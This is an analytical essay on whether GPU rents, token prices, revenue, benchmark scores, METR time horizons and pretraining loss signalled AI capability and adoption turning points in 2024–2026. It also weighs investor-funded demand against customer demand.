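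Shares in CoreWeave and Nvidia fell on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue, and so did shares in other companies that depend on this spending. Deutscher reports that the neoclouds Nebius and IREN lost 11%, and the chip companies AMD and Broadcom lost about 8%. One would expect this if the shares depend on the same source of money, though Nvidia's late accounts probably contributed.

OpenAI's flat revenue is not good evidence that AI use has stopped growing. Forlini reports that customers received OpenAI's latest model poorly and that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share. OpenAI had also cut its prices. If every customer paid half as much per token, flat revenue from tokens would mean use had doubled. Two months is also a short period, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the annualised figure.

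### GPUs are busy, unlike dark fibre

The best argument against the comparison with telecoms is that customers are using the GPUs. Providers sold out of on-demand H100s in early 2026, and the one-year rental rate was 41% higher in April than in October 2025. November prices from other indices are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that the rate has returned to its level of a year ago. Bandwidth prices, by contrast, were already falling while telecoms companies were still building. Cloud revenue is also growing quickly. Alphabet reported in July that its cloud revenue had risen 82%, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026).

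This is strong evidence that the industry has not yet built too much. It is weaker evidence that the demand will last, because a GPU is just as busy when a laboratory rents it with investors' money as when customers pay for it. Some of Alphabet's cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, in which it has invested. In the telecoms bubble, anyone who could inspect the network could at least see the excess as dark fibre.

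A glut of GPUs would probably leave behind less value than the glut of fibre did. Internet companies could use fibre years after it was laid, but a GPU that sits idle for five years has to compete with much better chips when demand returns.

### Separating paying customers from investors

Several observations would help to show who is really paying for AI:

| Observation | If customers are paying | If investors are paying |
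|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' revenue | Covers most of their costs | Covers only part of their costs |
| Chipmakers' accounts | Cash arrives soon after delivery | Loans to customers and unpaid bills grow faster than sales |
| New one-year GPU contracts | Mostly with companies that are profitable without new funding | Mostly with start-ups that need new funding |
| A large laboratory cuts its spending | Others rent its GPUs at a similar rate | Rents fall and GPUs stand idle |

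A laboratory's revenue alone does not show whether demand will last, because a start-up may buy tokens with its investors' money. If such start-ups provided a third of a laboratory's revenue, the laboratory could break even and still lose a third of its sales when their funding ended. An analyst would have to know where the laboratory's customers get their money, which companies rarely publish.

A spending cut by a large laboratory would be the most informative of these events, and OpenAI's trouble raising money makes one more likely. If GPU rents held up afterwards, other customers must have wanted the GPUs at about the same price. A fall in rents would be harder to interpret. If the number of GPUs in use and the number of tokens customers pay for kept growing, the owners would be in the same position as the telecoms companies in 2002, when prices fell while people used the service more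 than ever. If GPU use and paid tokens fell too, investors had probably been paying for much of the demand.

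## Prices and benchmark forecasts compared, 2024 to 2026

GPU rents, token prices and revenue mostly reflect how much people use AI. The table compares them with two benchmark measures of what AI can do.

| Date | Capabilities index (trend line) | Longest 50% time horizon | One-year H100 rate | Token price at equal capability | Laboratories' revenue, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 142 | – | $2.00 | 100 | $6.4 billion |
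| Second quarter of 2025 | 147 | 2.0 hours (o3) | $1.95 | – | – |
| August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | 153 | – | $1.70 | – | – |
| End of 2025 | 156 | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | $1.78 | 44 | $30.4 billion |
| March 2026 | 159 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | $2.35 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 162 | – | – | 47 | $73 billion |
| November 2026 | 168 (record score 174) | – | – | – | $108 billion |

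The index column follows a straight line with a slope of 14 points a year, which *Trends in AI* from Epoch AI still gave in November 2026. The horizons for 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon column stops in March because METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The H100 rates are midpoints from SemiAnalysis. The token prices are approximate and calculated from Zhu's rates of change, with January 2025 set to 100.

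Revenue is used here as a proxy for adoption. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and cover OpenAI and Anthropic, plus xAI at the end of 2025. The last two are OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026, multiplied by four.

### Capability sped up while rents fell

Progress on the capabilities index rose from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each of four records of AI progress and checked how well the curves predicted the following six months. In three of the records, including the index and METR's time horizons, progress became roughly two to three times faster with reasoning models. The fourth, a set of coding problems that allows five attempts and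 no outside tools, showed no change. The three that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. This makes it easier to train models in these fields, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The agreement between the index and the time horizons is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that a shared measurement problem could explain why both sped up in 2024. For instance, if developers began training models on tasks that resemble common tests, scores on many tests would rise together.

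GPU rents did not signal the faster rise in AI capability, since the one-year H100 rate kept falling until October 2025. Token prices didn't clearly signal it either. Zhu cites an OECD measure of quality-adjusted AI prices that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. Zhu's own index then fell 40% a year. The two are not directly comparable, partly because the OECD measure also covers models that don't produce text, but they don't show prices falling faster after capability sped up. The first large drop in Zhu's index came in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models were released.

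Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in 2025, while the H100 rental rate fell 11%. An analyst who relied on rents that year would have been wrong about adoption as well as capability. The thirteen-month gap between the turning points in the two series is weak evidence that rents responded late to the new models, because each series has only one clear turning point in this period and even unrelated series would have some gap between them.

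### The winter of coding agents

Demand for coding agents rose sharply in the winter of 2025–26, when Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in about a quarter. Time horizons were the best early sign that agents were improving. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, but noted that progress had been much slower.

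In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2.3 hours. Doubling that every 135 days gives 5.9 hours for February 2026. METR later changed its set of tasks and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours, which would have made the forecast 9.1 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that February. Someone extending the trend in August would have correctly expected much more capable agents but underestimated how capable they would be.

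However, a forecast of task length isn't enough to predict when customers will start paying. Nobody had established that demand would surge once agents could handle tasks of five hours, rather than two or twenty. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, about a month before the sharpest rise in H100 rents. The one-year rate passed $2.00 in late January, according to SemiAnalysis. To predict that rise from METR's result, someone would have had to know already how task length related to demand.

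The capabilities index showed no obvious break that winter because the best score in the industry kept rising at about the same rate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory separately and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic sped up only in late 2025, when its rate of progress roughly doubled. Its faster progress didn't change the overall trend at first because Anthropic was still catching up.

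METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the idea of a change at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic reached the same stage in training reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The assessment came out in November 2026, too late to serve as a warning about the previous winter.

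Rents rose as demand did, so they were a coincident indicator at best. A direct count of agents' work would have been more useful. SemiAnalysis tracks the share of programmers' daily code changes that come from Claude Code, and projected in the spring that this share would exceed 20% by the end of 2026.

### When token prices stopped falling

Zhu's quality-adjusted token price stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026. If falling prices measured technical progress well, capability should have stalled too.

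Flat token prices did not mean that AI progress had stalled. Claude Fable 5's record score in June was on the existing trend line, and time horizons passed the limit of what METR could measure. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 12 points higher in November, twice the gain that the trend line predicted for those five months, so progress may have been speeding up again.

Rising rents were a better sign during these months. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing might rise if algorithms improved faster than the supply of chips. This fits early 2026, since better algorithms make each GPU-hour more valuable, but it fits the previous speed-up badly, because the H100 rental rate fell throughout the first year of reasoning models. Chip supply could explain the difference, but then an analyst would have to account for supply before using rents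 to draw conclusions about algorithms.

### Three turning points are very few

Three turning points are too few to establish that one indicator is better than another. A worthless indicator with a 50% chance of moving in the right direction at each turning point would be right all three times in one case out of eight. An indicator would have to be right five times in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation, because a worthless one would do that only about 3% of the time.

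Using monthly data doesn't help much, because most of these series move in the same direction for many months at a time, and each such stretch amounts to one observation. The capabilities index rose throughout 2025 while the H100 rate fell, so a statistical analysis of that year would suggest that better AI makes GPUs cheaper. In early 2026 both rose, and the same analysis would suggest the opposite.

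The three turning points also occurred during a single investment boom, and analysts noticed them because they were striking. For a fair test, analysts would need to choose the indicator, the direction and the maximum delay beforehand, and also count the times when the indicator moved and nothing followed.

### Forecasts based on time horizons

Published forecasts are a better test because people made them before they knew the result. METR's original trend, with time horizons doubling every seven months, was slightly too slow for 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models that year, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than the trend predicted.

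In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and allowed for slightly faster growth than the long-run trend. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

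The evidence against her forecast was weaker than this suggests. If the time horizon had grown steadily from 5 hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026, it would have been about 7 hours in early February. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was consistent with her forecast. Later models suggest that she was too cautious, but given METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours, its tasks can't be used to score a 24-hour forecast precisely.

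*METR time horizons* reported that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, took up a larger share of computing spending. So far there is no clear sign of the slowdown. METR updated its measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

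The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks METR uses. When it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from a factor of 10 to a factor of 17. The task set is particularly weak on long tasks, because METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

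Errors in these human times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

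Errors can still distort comparisons between models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40% but made little difference to most other models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 may therefore have been smaller than it appeared.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue for 2025

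A survey run by the organisation AI Digest gives a rare opportunity to compare forecasts of capability and adoption by the same people. It asked 421 people to predict several measures for the end of 2025. Most had fairly short careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
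|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue, yearly rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
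| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, except on Cybench. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so they did not consistently underestimate AI's effects on society.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

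The comparison is somewhat unfair to the revenue forecasts because benchmark scores have an upper limit and revenue does not. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Anyone who answered after that and didn't predict a fall could be wrong about SWE-bench Verified by at most about 28 points.

Still, the result is a reason to be wary of forecasting adoption from benchmarks. Respondents could predict how well models would score and still underestimate how much customers would pay. Falling H100 rents would not have improved their revenue forecasts, and might have led them to predict even less revenue. Nvidia's share price, which had implied rapid growth in chip sales, was a better indicator.

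Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence of whose timelines are right. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in the survey as those who expected it later. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about how close those scores bring AI to doing everyone's work.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The survey's results will show whether the 2025 error about revenue recurs in 2026.

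### Scores and useful work

The Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, shows that a low benchmark score can be a poor guide to later progress. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

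In October 2025, there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Even a bold forecast that the score would double every four months would have given only 24% by November 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains why a very low score is uninformative. If a test is too hard, a poor model and a much better one both score close to zero, so models can improve a great deal before their scores rise.

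H100 rents reached their low the same month the index came out. An observer could have concluded from these two facts that AI would be of little commercial use for some time, but demand for coding agents took off soon after.

Benchmarks can also make models look more useful than they are. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the same share were rejected for the 80.9% score at the end of 2025, about 40% of all solutions would have been good enough to use without further work.

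METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America summarises them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks depend on judgement, which is harder to train because a computer can't check the answer.

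Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. He compared extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes.

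The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the longer horizons from scores on the capabilities index rather than taking them from METR's measurements. Company staff may also give AI tasks that are impossible or badly explained. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short even if it does well on most long tasks. Naam also lacked comparable data from Anthropic, whose model led the index in November. But errors of this kind would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. Hong also found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that the gap is substantial.

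### A signal in the pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that neither public benchmarks nor prices had revealed. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token $x_i$ that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is $e^L$, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

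OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, all tested on code from its own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The loss is seriously limited as a measure of general AI progress because it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. It would therefore have missed the entire speed-up of 2024. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing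 the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses that the loss leaves out this later stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress does not show up in the loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the capabilities index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this also applies to closed models, the loss would not reflect about half of recent progress.

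By contrast, the faster fall since February 2026 has no clear counterpart in the benchmarks. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then be much better at predicting text without an equal improvement in its test scores.

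Prices gave no sign of better pretraining either, although they can in principle reflect private information and OpenAI's staff could see the loss falling for months before outsiders could. H100 rents were rising in February, but customers' demand for agents and the shortage of memory chips were enough to explain the rise. Token prices at equal capability were flat.

It is also unclear whether the fast decline will last. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated improvements at once. This is plausible, since catching up would produce a long flat period followed by a sudden drop. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting improvement in research would keep the loss falling quickly through 2027. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI keeps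 publishing the figures. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from the way OpenAI measured it, and notes that the company admits its sample of unseen text is small.
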